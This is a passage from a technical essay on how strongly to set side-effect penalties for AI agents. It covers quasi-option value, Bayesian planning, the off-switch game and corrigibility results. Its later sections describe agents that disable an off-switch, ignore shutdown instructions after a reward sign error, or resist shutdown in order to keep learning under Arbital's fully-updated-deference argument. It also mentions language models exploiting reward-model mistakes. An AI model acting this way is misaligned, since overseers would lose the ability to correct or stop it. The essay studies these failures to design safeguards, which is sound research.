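Suppose there is one chance for complete news to arrive, with probability p, and the agent doesn't otherwise plan for it. With second-period amounts already discounted, the correct charge for an action that leads to s′ when waiting would lead to b is

p · { [A(b) − A(s′)] − [N(b) − N(s′)] }

A is average attainable utility and N is the value of a state without learning. If news is certain, the charge for clearing is (17 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 5. A penalty based on attainable utility equals this amount under four conditions:

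1. Its auxiliary rewards are the owner's possible objectives at their true size, weighted by their true probabilities.
2. Its strength matches the chance that news arrives in time.
3. It does not charge for gains in attainable utility, and it subtracts them from the losses.
4. It leaves out any value that the agent's expected reward already includes.

If the action leaves nothing more to learn, as clearing does, the penalty is the whole quasi-option value of waiting. Otherwise, it is the part of that value that the action eliminates. With more periods, the designer also has to add the value of information that might arrive later.

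The third condition can change the decision. Suppose clearing in the second period costs 3 more than clearing now, so an agent that waits and finds the wood worthless gets 7 instead of 10. Waiting for the news is then worth (7 + 24)/2 = 15.5, and the agent should clear now for 16. Compared with waiting, clearing now loses 14 under one objective and gains 3 under the other. If gains offset losses, the average loss is 5.5. Subtracting the 2 already counted leaves a penalty of 3.5, so the agent values clearing at 12.5 and waiting at 12, and it clears. The penalty would be 5 if it ignored gains and 6.5 if it penalised them, and either would make the agent wait.

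Relative reachability ignores gains and attainable utility preservation penalises them, so neither meets the third condition. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli's exact penalty does, but they say that choosing between these rules in existing methods, like choosing a baseline, "remains more of an art than a science".

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, come closer with a modified penalty. They object that existing methods ignore the possibility of learning more about the reward and so discourage whole plans that have a large effect. They want an agent to start such a plan, stop just before an action that would destroy option value, and find out more. Their agent therefore plans without the penalty and applies it only when choosing its next action:

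choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) − λ · E[max(Qᵣ(s, ∅) − Qᵣ(s, a), 0)]

E averages over reward functions r, weighting each by how likely the agent currently thinks it is. If only one remains possible, the best action carries no penalty, because it is at least as good as doing nothing under that reward function. The penalty therefore stops affecting the agent's choice once the agent has nothing left to learn about the reward function. The penalty also grows with the stakes.

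Their penalty still has no term for whether news is coming. In the clearing example, clearing lowers the total from 24 to 16 under one objective and raises it from 10 to 16 under the other, so the average loss is 4, counting the gain as zero loss. With λ = 1, the value they usually used, clearing scores 16 − 4 = 12 and not clearing also scores 12, so the agent has no preference, whether the news is certain to come or will never come.

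### The case for a fixed premium

A designer who can't list the owner's possible objectives can't calculate A or N. Attainable utility preservation avoids this problem by using random rewards, which work in small grids because attainable utilities under different rewards are correlated. The correlation helps identify which actions destroy options, but it doesn't show how much those options are worth or whether anyone will learn enough to use them.

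Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli expect existing penalties to be fairly insensitive to the true prior. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments suggest that this won't hold once the auxiliary rewards represent beliefs about the owner. Their agent had flour, which it could make into pasta or into dough for cake or toast. One source of evidence strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. The agent kept the flour when it combined the sources in a way that allowed for an owner who mainly wanted pasta, but made dough when it considered only cake and toast. Both choices preserved options, but for different sets of possible objectives.

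A better defence is that the written reward often omits something entirely. If the agent's reward omits the wood, the agent expects 16 from clearing now and only 10 from waiting and clearing later. This leaves out the wood's ordinary advantage of 2, so the full charge of 7 is correct when news is certain. If nobody will learn anything, the owner still loses that ordinary advantage, but the correct charge is only 2. This defence therefore doesn't support a premium that stays the same whether or not news will arrive.

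The size of the penalty matters less when caution gives up little reward. In the box task with γ = 0.996, going around the vase lowers the agent's return by only about 0.008. Any penalty above that protects the vase, and if the owner turns out not to care about it, the agent has lost almost nothing. A fixed penalty is therefore easiest to defend for avoidable accidents, and harder to defend for decisions like the clearing example, where waiting means giving up a large payment.

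Research on business investment gives more support to simple rules. In *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, McDonald (1998) studied a firm that can build a project now or later while the project's value keeps changing. With a discount rate of 12% and annual volatility of 30%, the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.63 times its cost, but any threshold between 1.35 and 2.12 captures at least 90% of the value of being able to wait. Fixed rules, such as requiring a 20% return, generally captured at least half of this value and often 90%. Waiting too long usually lost less value than investing too soon, and a given mistake mattered less when the option was more valuable.

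This supports using a rough premium when useful news keeps arriving, as it does in McDonald's model. The rules worked least well when volatility was low, because they made firms wait when there was little to learn. In the worst case, where a rival might also take the project, a fixed threshold of 1.5 captured only 20% of the option's value. The clearing example without news is a more extreme case of waiting with little to learn.

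Real firms may not use a fixed premium either. *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting* found that firms behave as though they add a premium to their cost of capital when deciding which projects to accept. It argues that this premium depends on the value of being able to defer an investment.

Turner and colleagues offered λ only as a loose expression of how wrong the reward function might be, so they did not claim to measure the value of information. Doubt about the reward is a good reason to consider a penalty, but it can't determine how large the penalty should be. Two designers may doubt the same reward function equally, though one will review it tomorrow and the other never will. If λ expresses only their doubt, both will choose the same λ, even though the quasi-option value in the clearing example is 5 for the first designer and zero for the second.

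## Setting the penalty's strength from learning speed and discounting

The penalty's strength should depend on how long designers will take to correct the reward function. To calculate the strength, they need the probability of a correction at each step and the discount rate.

### The weight on what follows a correction

Suppose designers reveal the true objective with probability p after each action, as in the recursion for U. The chance that they do so after exactly k steps is p(1 − p)^(k−1), and rewards that far away count for γ^k of their size. Adding up all the possible dates gives the expected discounted weight on the value of the agent's position after the correction:

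weight = γp + γ²p(1 − p) + γ³p(1 − p)² + … = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If r is the discount rate per step, so that γ = 1/(1 + r), the weight is also p/(p + r). The weight has the same form in continuous time, the arrival rate divided by the sum of the arrival rate and the discount rate. At γ = 0.996, r is about 0.004, so the weight is one half when a correction takes 250 steps on average.

The table uses γ = 0.996. Its last two columns change one assumption each.

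| Arrival rate p | Average wait in steps | Weight | Weight if the correction always comes on the average date | Weight if the option disappears after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Suppose that learning a wood's value would be worth 5 whenever the news arrived, and that the agent would otherwise leave the wood standing. If the agent doesn't plan for news, the right one-off penalty for clearing the wood is 5 times the weight, or about 4.8, 3.6 and 1.0 at the three arrival rates.

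Designers who know the date of their next review should use γ^T as the weight, where T is the number of steps until then. For a review in exactly 1,000 steps, the weight is 0.02. A correction that could come at any time but takes 1,000 steps on average has ten times that weight, because it may come early.

Both p and γ depend on the length of a step. An agent that takes ten actions a day and expects a correction after 20 days has p = 0.005 and a weight of 0.55. If its designers make it act ten times as often, p falls to 0.0005. Unless they also raise γ to about 0.9996, the weight drops to 0.11, even though the owner's patience and the expected time to correction haven't changed.

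Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli multiply their exact penalty for the delayed specification game by p/(1 − p), which is only about 0.01 at p = 0.01. But their agent incurs the penalty at every step until the correction comes. For a permanent loss, with their discount factor of (1 − p)γ, these penalties add up to exactly the weight in the table. The multiplier approaches zero as p approaches zero, so the penalty should become less conservative when designers expect a later correction. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli write that the multiplier goes to infinity and conclude the opposite.

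The same λ can therefore have very different effects, depending on how often the agent receives the penalty for a change. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment receives the penalty only once. If it compares its state with the starting state instead, it receives the penalty for a broken vase at every later step. At γ = 0.996, a penalty of 1 at every later step adds up to 249, so designers who switch from one comparison to the other have to choose λ again.

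### Thresholds for waiting

In the clearing example, where waiting is worth 12 + 5p and clearing is worth 16, the agent should wait only if p exceeds 0.8.

Chichilnisky and Heal (1993), in *Global Environmental Risks*, give a simple test for the case where news is certain. Let b₀ be the benefit of preserving now, which is negative if preserving has a cost. Let b₂ be the benefit of having preserved if the future turns out favourably, and q the probability that it does. Preserving is right if

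b₀ + q · b₂ > 0

The sum omits the unfavourable outcome because the decision-maker will stop preserving if it occurs. In the clearing example, b₀ is −6 and b₂ is 24 − 10 = 14. With q = ½, the sum is −6 + 7 = 1, which is the gain from waiting.

Chichilnisky and Heal assume a discount rate of zero. If second-period payoffs count for only a fraction δ of their size, the sum becomes −6 + 7δ, so the agent should wait only if δ exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86. When the news is also uncertain, the condition is δ(2 + 5p) > 6.

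| δ | Clear now | Wait, with news certain | Arrival rate above which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 15.5 | 16.15 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 15.3 | 0.93 |
| 0.85 | 14.5 | 14.45 | None |

The correct penalty for clearing is 5pδ. It can be too small to change the decision if news is unlikely (low p) or the owner is impatient (low δ).

Here the agent gives up a single payment of 6 by waiting. In other tasks, keeping an option open costs something at every step, for example when a robot has to keep driving around a fragile object. If the cost is c per step until the news arrives, and the agent gains G from still having the option at that point, it should keep the option open only if

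γ · p · G > c

With G = 5 and p = 0.001, the agent can lose up to about 0.005 per step before waiting stops being worthwhile. Making the agent more patient barely changes this limit. Raising γ from 0.996 to 0.9999 increases the weight on the news from 0.20 to 0.91, but it also increases the weight on future losses from waiting for it.

### Charging less as beliefs sharpen

The charge also has to change as the agent learns. The table shows how much an agent in the second period would gain from learning the wood's true value, given the probability q that the wood is worth 24.

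| q | Best choice without the truth | Value of learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Clear, 10 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | Clear, 10 | 3.5 |
| 0.42 | Either, 10 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | Keep, 12 | 5 |
| 0.75 | Keep, 18 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | Keep, 21.6 | 1 |
| 1 | Keep, 24 | 0 |

Learning the truth is worth most when the agent is indifferent between its two choices, and nothing when it is already certain. An unexpected report can raise this value. If the report lowers the agent's confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, the agent has more to gain from further news than before. But before any report arrives, the agent can't expect the value to rise on average.

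With the survey that is right 75% of the time, a favourable result raises q from 0.5 to 0.75 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.25. Learning the truth after the survey is then worth 2.5 or 3.5, depending on the result, which averages 3. The survey is worth 2, because it raises the value of waiting from 12 to 14. These two values add up to the original 5. A designer who keeps the penalty at 5 after the survey is still counting the value of information that the agent already has.

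If a survey is the only information that will ever arrive, the charge should reflect only the survey's value. A survey that is right with probability a is worth 12a − 7 if a exceeds 7/12, and zero otherwise. It is worth 2 if it is right 75% of the time and 3.8 if it is right 90% of the time. Neither value justifies waiting in the clearing example, where the survey must be worth more than 4 and so must be right more than about 92% of the time.

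Information often arrives gradually. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, model a planner who decides in each of three periods whether to control pollution and learns a little more before each new decision. They calculate a separate correction for each period, equal to the value of later information if the planner controls pollution now minus its value if the planner doesn't. The second period's correction also depends on what the planner did in the first. A single λ, fixed before the agent starts work, would match this sequence of corrections only by luck.

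Fisher and Hanemann also consider damage that becomes permanent only after a delay, so the planner can still act on information that arrives during the delay. Similarly, an agent that deletes a file with a 20-step backup can restore it if the designers object within those 20 steps. At γ = 0.996 and p = 0.1, the weight on an objection that comes too late is 0.11, compared with 0.96 without a backup. At p = 0.01, it is 0.54 instead of 0.71, so a short-lived backup helps much less when the designers are slower to object.

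An agent can also learn about p. Suppose it thinks its designers are equally likely to be attentive, with p = 0.1, or inattentive, with p = 0.001. The average weight is 0.58. After 20 steps without a correction, the probability that they are attentive has fallen to about 0.11 and the average weight to 0.28. The penalty should fall by about half, even though the agent has learned nothing about its objective, because the agent has less reason to expect a correction soon.

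### Discounting time and discounting distance

In relative reachability, the planning discount γ applies to delay, and the reachability discount γᵣ applies to the distance between states. Krakovna and colleagues keep the two separate and allow γᵣ to be 1, although γ must be less than 1.

A designer with an impatient owner might set γ at 0.9. If γᵣ were also 0.9, moving a state ten steps further away would reduce its reachability by 65%, and the agent would have a strong reason not to rearrange any furniture. With γᵣ = 1, the extra distance doesn't reduce reachability, and the agent is penalized only for changes it might never be able to reverse. The owner's impatience justifies giving less weight to later corrections, but it doesn't make moving a chair more harmful.

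Attainable utility preservation has no separate reachability discount, and a low discount factor γ makes its agents reluctant to move. Reaching a steady source of reward one step later lowers the discounted total by a fraction of 1 − γ, which is 0.4% at γ = 0.996 and 50% at γ = 0.5. At the lower value, every step the agent takes noticeably changes what it could achieve under some auxiliary reward.

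Turner and colleagues found this when they varied γ in their small grids. At low values, the auxiliary Q-values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so moving brought a substantial penalty. In Options, the grid with the crate, the agent did best at a γ of about 0.996. Performance fell as γ approached 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary Q-values. The best γ was a compromise between free movement and easy learning, so it doesn't measure how long an owner would wait for a correction. Episodes in these grids lasted at most 20 steps, but at a γ of 0.996 a correction keeps half its weight after 173 steps.

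### Option value as a lower discount rate

According to *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), uncertainty about future preferences can create an option value that, under certain conditions, is equivalent to a lower discount rate on future benefits. This suggests that designers could take a shortcut by making an AI agent more patient instead of using the penalty.

*Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) models a society that uses up a fixed stock of a resource. At a random date, people's enjoyment of the resource is multiplied by either 1 + α or 1 − β. If the average multiplier is 1, society should use the resource exactly as if preferences would never change. Uncertainty gives it a reason to conserve more only if people expect to value the resource more on average.

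Chichilnisky and Heal show the same thing with two periods, where the discount factor is multiplied by the average multiplier. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and there is a 20% chance that the next generation will value the resource 50% more and an 80% chance that it will value it the same. The average multiplier is 1.1, so society should plan as if the discount factor were 0.99. This lowers the discount rate from about 11% to 1%.

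But this effect comes entirely from the higher average, not from quasi-option value. Multiplying all enjoyment of the resource by the same number doesn't change the best way to use what is left, so people would do the same thing after either piece of news, and the information has no value. An agent that maximises average reward over its prior already takes the higher average into account.

Greater patience also can't protect something the reward function leaves out. In the box task, the robot still broke the vase with γ at 0.996. The solution to the delayed specification game even makes the agent less patient about its provisional reward, which surprised Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli. With γ = 0.996 and p = 0.01, the discount factor before the correction is only 0.986, because the provisional reward will probably stop mattering before long. The agent accounts for what happens after the correction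 through average attainable utility.

### How researchers choose λ

In the published experiments, researchers chose λ based on the agent's behavior. For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values and kept the best. Such a grid search needs a score based on the true objective, which designers don't have when they most need a penalty.

Turner and colleagues suggest a way to set the penalty's strength, λ, without estimating learning speed. Designers start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. When they varied λ in the Options environment, side effects began to appear at small values. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task, because the penalty for reaching the goal was larger than the goal reward of 1. This upper limit comes from the goal reward and the rule for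 ending episodes, so it would be the same whether a correction was due in ten steps or never.

The limit also affected the off-switch test. With two simpler versions of the penalty, one without a model of the grid and one that used the starting state as its baseline, the agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At that strength, it had no reason to reach the goal.

For the future-task reward, Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest λ that still allowed the agent to complete its task. This method and lowering λ until the agent is useful both work well when there is a safe way to do the task, as in the box task. Both fail when the task is itself irreversible. In the clearing example, an agent that doesn't plan for news waits only if the charge is above 4. If its task is to clear the wood, both methods set the charge just below 4, because a higher charge makes the agent look useless.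 The agent then clears the wood even when news is certain to come and waiting would be worth 1 more.

In SafeLife, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tuned their settings on the building task with few green cells and reused them in the other three tasks. They raised the penalty's strength, λ, steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. A penalty that weakens as beliefs about the objective become more certain would move in the opposite direction, but their schedule tracked training progress rather than new information about the objective. When they tried higher final values, the agent became more conservative at 0.5 and stopped moving entirely as λ rose further.

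Even the tests of the delayed specification game didn't take λ from the theory. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli set it at 0.01, but they also multiplied the goal reward by 0.004 because the agent could collect it at every step. This is equivalent to a λ of 2.5 with the original reward. They corrected the agent at step 10, so discounting gave what followed a weight of 0.996¹⁰, or 0.96. The equivalent λ was more than twice this weight, though the two are only loosely comparable because random auxiliary rewards needn't have the same stakes as the true objective.

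Overman and Bayati object that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target. They instead adjust λ while the agent works, raising it after a loss and lowering it otherwise, so that the average loss settles at or below a target. Designers can use that average to see how much has gone wrong, but it isn't a value of information, because it doesn't measure whether waiting would have brought new information or how much that information could have improved the agent's choice.

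## Deciding whether a Bayesian agent needs a penalty

The penalties calculated so far were for agents that don't plan for new information. A Bayesian agent accounts for what it might learn, so if its probabilities are right and it can finish the calculation, it already has a reason to preserve every option worth preserving. Adding a penalty can't improve its decisions and may make them worse.

### Planning over beliefs

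To plan this way, the agent treats its own belief as part of the state. Suppose it can see the state of the world, s, but not which reward function θ is true. Let b be its current probabilities over the possible θ. The pair (s, b) contains everything the agent needs to choose an action, so it can plan over pairs just as an ordinary agent plans over states:

V(s, b) = max over a of { Σ over θ of b(θ) · R_θ(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′, b′)] }

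Here b′ is the belief after the agent has applied Bayes' rule to whatever it observes next.

A decision process is partially observed if some of the state is hidden from the agent. It is Bayes-adaptive if the hidden part is a fixed fact about the process itself, such as its rewards or the effects of actions. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) explains that the best policy over pairs of state and belief is also best for an agent facing the original, unknown process, and that the agent can find it by working backwards from the last period. The recursion for U and the game that Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli solved are both simple cases with two kinds of belief, the prior and certainty.

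The last term of the equation accounts for every future use of information. If the agent would keep the wood after one report and clear it after another, V(s′, b′) already includes the value of the better choice in each case. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the optimal policy therefore chooses actions both for their reward and for information that can lead to more reward. Information that cannot lead to more reward adds nothing to an action's value. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future returns, which agrees with the third test for quasi-option value.

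In the clearing example, a Bayesian agent with a 0.5 chance of hearing the news in time values waiting at 14.5 and clearing at 16, so it clears. If its designers add a penalty of 5 for clearing, clearing scores 11. The agent then waits and does 1.5 worse on average than if it had cleared.

| Chance of news | Waiting | Clearing | Choice without a charge | Choice with a charge of 5 | Loss caused by the charge |
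|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 16 | Clear | Wait | 4 |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 16 | Clear | Wait | 1.5 |
| 1 | 17 | 16 | Wait | Wait | 0 |

The charge changes the agent's choice only where that choice was already right. Scaling the charge with the chance of news, p, doesn't solve this. If the charge is 5p, the exact quasi-option value, the agent compares 16 − 5p with 12 + 5p and waits whenever p is above 0.4. The correct threshold is 0.8, but the agent's is half that because it counts the quasi-option value twice.

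### Leaving the decision to someone who knows

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known argument that uncertainty alone can make an agent safe. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but only the person knows U. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

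Suppose the robot is deciding in the second period whether to clear the wood. Compared with leaving it standing, clearing gains 10 if the wood is worthless and loses 14 if it is valuable. Clearing without asking is therefore worth −2 on average. An owner who knows the wood's worth will allow clearing only in the first case, so asking is worth ½ × 10 = 5. The robot's incentive to leave its off-switch alone is

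E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = 5 − 0 = 5

The robot's incentive to defer to its owner is again a quasi-option value, with the owner's decision as the new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is never negative if the owner is rational, and that it is positive if the robot also thinks U could be positive or negative. They compare their proof to the theorem that free information can't make a rational decision-maker expect to do worse.

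The incentive shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. Asking an owner who gives the wrong answer with probability e is worth 5 − 12e to the robot, so it has no reason to ask one who is wrong more than about 42% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and reach a similar conclusion. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off-switch.

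Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss grew with the number of available actions.

The game has only one decision, and the person's response is the only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

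### When the prior is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the agent's probabilities are right. Suppose instead that the agent thinks the wood will be worth 0 or 12, when it will really be worth 0 or 24. Even if news is certain to come, the agent values waiting at ½ × 10 + ½ × 12 = 11, so it clears the land now for 16. Waiting is really worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 24 = 17. If the agent waited and got good news, it would keep the wood even if it still valued it at only 12, because cleared land would then be worth 10.

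This agent needs a penalty of 6, the amount by which it undervalues waiting. With that penalty, it scores clearing at 10 and waiting at 11, which restores the true margin of 1. The penalty equals neither the true quasi-option value of 5 nor the value of 1 that the agent would calculate from its own prior.

An agent that errs in the other direction needs the opposite correction. If clearing pays 8 today and the agent thinks the wood will be worth 0 or 36, it values waiting at 23 and clearing at 18. It therefore waits, although clearing is better by 1, and a penalty on clearing would push it further toward waiting.

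*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) bounds the reward an agent can lose by having the wrong prior. The bound is the range of rewards times the number of steps times the probability that the agent behaves differently than it would with the right prior. This bound can be far too high to use for setting a penalty. For the agent that expects 0 or 12, the range is 24, the number of steps is 2 and the probability is 1, so the bound is 48, while the actual loss is 1.

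The errors that worry designers most also affect how an agent responds to correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tested the claim that uncertain agents accept shutdown. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early form of the assistance game.) In its example, a hidden number θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives a reward of 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. The agent learns about θ from the person's advice. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error has made the agent believe the risky action's reward is 2 + 52θ.

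The faulty agent rates the risky action best whatever θ is, so it ignores both advice to the contrary and a shutdown instruction. In 5% of cases it causes a loss of 50. Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

Carey didn't test a penalty, but we can use the same numbers to work out what one would have to do. The faulty agent can't learn θ from the advice, so it values the risky action at the average of 2 and 54, which is 28. The table assumes honest advice and no off-switch.

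| Charge for the risky action | Working agent | Faulty agent | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes the risk only when θ = 0 | Always takes the risk | −1.05 |
| 5 | Never takes the risk | Always takes the risk | −1.5 |
| 28 | Never takes the risk | Never takes the risk | 1 |

The small penalty is worse than none because it makes the working agent give up a harmless gain without stopping the faulty one. The faulty agent weighs the penalty against its own mistaken estimate, so the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the mistake.

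Carey's remedy was to program the agent to obey shutdown instructions whatever it believes. If the person gives the right instructions, this raises the average to 0.9. The remedy fails if the agent can avoid the place where it would receive the instruction. Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown worked only when avoiding the button left the agent worse off. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that keeps working even if the prior or the reward function is wrong.

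Carey demonstrated the failure only for a sign error, but argues that trivial changes to the example would show a wrong prior causing it too. The earlier theorems still hold under their own assumptions, which are demanding. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if it knows the relevant hidden facts, can carry out the shutdown, knows what the person has observed, and faces a person who never asks for shutdown unnecessarily. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement over whether it is desirable for an agent to obey only when it sees a reason to. Disobedience may help the owner if the agent's model is sound, but owners usually try to shut an agent down because its model no longer looks sound.

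### Possibilities outside the prior

A prior can also leave something out altogether, and adding hypotheses helps only if they cover what was left out. *AssistanceZero* scaled assistance games from about ten possible reward settings to about 10^400, but those settings all describe structures that someone might want to build. Even a prior that large can omit preferences about anything else, such as the neighbour's garden.

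In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) study decision-makers who haven't yet worked out everything they care about. Two people who both want an orange may think they can only fight over it or split it, until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, pausing to draw such distinctions has positive expected value. They also show how an agent can represent options nobody has thought of by giving some probability to a catch-all category.

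A designer who adds a catch-all has to guess both its probability and the value at stake, which is no easier than guessing the size of a penalty. Suppose the agent's prior treats the wood as worthless, and the designer adds a 10% chance that it matters for some unknown reason. If news is certain to come, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × X, where X is the wood's worth if it does matter. The agent waits only if X is above 70. London and Mohseni's theorem doesn't provide these numbers, because it assumes that the agent's present valuation already equals its average valuation after further thought, which isn't true of an agent that has overlooked the wood.

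### Planners that take shortcuts

A correct prior is not enough if the agent can't finish the calculation. The number of possible beliefs grows so quickly that most of the planning methods covered in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* are approximations, and their errors don't all bias the agent in the same direction.

The simplest shortcut replaces the possible reward functions with their average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is exact if the agent can't learn more about its reward. If it can, the shortcut omits all the quasi-option value. Another shortcut, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call this optimistic in general but identify a class of assistance games in which it is exact.

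| Planner | Value of waiting when p = 0.5 | Choice | Correct charge for clearing, p = 0.5 | Correct charge for clearing, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 14.5 | Clear | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward | 12 | Clear | 2.5 | 5 |
| Certainty after one step | 17 | Wait, losing 1.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

The economists' correction fits only the average-reward planner. The planner that expects certainty already waits too often, so it would need a subsidy for clearing.

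A third kind of planner values one piece of information at a time. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) uses such short-sighted estimates and leaves the full calculation over beliefs to later work. These estimates can miss information that is useful only in combination. For example, a single survey of the wood that is right 57% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent keeps the wood whatever the result. Two independent surveys are worth about 0.33, because if both are unfavourable, the wood's expected worth falls to 8.7 and the agent clears it. The appropriate penalty would then also be about 0.33, far below the 5 for perfect information.

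Designers therefore need to know which shortcut their agent takes before they decide on a penalty. They can find out by testing it on problems small enough to solve exactly and comparing the value it assigns to waiting with the true value.

### An agent that stops deferring

An uncertain agent defers because it expects to learn something from people. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this reason can disappear. Suppose an agent has narrowed its objective to two equally likely candidates and scores outcomes out of 10. If it acts now, its best compromise scores 4 under either objective. If it shuts down, people will achieve 6 under the true one, so shutdown is better than acting now. But the agent might avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which objective is true, and then achieve 9. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still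 uncertain.

Making the agent believe that it can't learn the true objective doesn't keep it deferring to people. It defers only if it thinks their behaviour reflects that objective, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the agent averages over it and acts as though it had a fixed objective.

How serious this objection is depends on the agent's prior. Arbital grants that if all the available evidence would lead the agent to the right objective, its designers wouldn't need it to defer. They could tell it that the world is fragile and that a month's wait would teach it more, and it would choose to be careful. The objection therefore applies to priors that would lead the agent to a wrong objective, and Arbital argues that nobody knows how to write one that wouldn't. A second reply is that an agent of limited ability may never come close to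 using all the evidence, so it may stay uncertain for as long as people use it. That is reasonable for a narrow assistant, but Arbital's argument concerns agents capable enough to predict what they will eventually conclude.

An agent can become hard to correct well before it is certain. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Placing a block at the side is the only good next move for the shape the person wants, but for the other shape, placing one on top is equally good. If the robot assigns probability b to the right shape and then sees the person place a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises b to 2b/(1 + b). A robot that starts at 0.3 reaches only 0.46, so it finishes the wrong shape even though the person had no better move. The robot does better if it assumes that people choose their moves partly to inform it,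 because it then treats the side block as a deliberate signal.

Quasi-option value can't protect against a confidently wrong agent. If the agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that the wood is valuable, it values learning the truth at 0.01 × 14 = 0.14. A penalty calculated from the agent's beliefs would also be only 0.14, even if the wood were actually worth 24.

Some recent work therefore treats obedience as a separate requirement. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet a standard set of five conditions for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class that includes chances to tamper with the reward. It ranks several reward functions so that the agent considers its task only after the safety requirements. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise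 models shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives the agent its reward after it has chosen an action but before the action takes effect, which removes the incentive to tamper with its future goals. None of these methods requires the agent to remain uncertain about what people want, so they could still work after a Bayesian agent becomes certain.

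### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

Another response to a doubtful model is to assume that uncertain rewards are low. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study this for language models that learn from people's ratings. A reward model predicts the ratings, and the language model may learn to exploit its mistakes. If the predicted reward has mean μ and variance σ² and follows a bell curve, they derive a cautious reward of

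μ − σ²/(2β)

where a smaller β means more distrust of the prediction. The deduction comes from imagining an adversary who can shift the predicted probabilities, at a cost. Without the adversary, the Bayesian derivation they use adds the same amount instead of subtracting it. Caution therefore enters as protection against wrong probabilities and doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. They also stress that the deduction is only as good as the variance estimate. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) makes a similar separation. It first updates a belief over several reward models according to their reliability, then shifts that belief towards the models that predict lower rewards.

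Pessimism doesn't necessarily preserve options. In the clearing example, the value of cleared land is known and the value of the standing wood is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues' exact formula, −β · log E[e^(−r/β)], applies to any distribution. With β = 12, it reduces the value of waiting for certain news from 17 to about 15.1, while clearing is still worth 16, so the pessimistic agent clears the wood and loses 1 in expected value. Pessimism favors preserving options when the irreversible action has the uncertain payoff, as with an untested chemical, but works against it when the uncertain value lies in what the action would destroy.

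### Pricing a penalty as insurance

A Bayesian agent can never gain from a penalty by its own beliefs, but its designers can, because they may doubt those beliefs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026) treat the prior as the designer's uncertainty, part of which exists only because nobody has had time to write down exactly what they want. They judge a design by its average result over that uncertainty, including uncertainty about which policy the finished agent will follow. A penalty can improve this average even if it looks wasteful to the agent.

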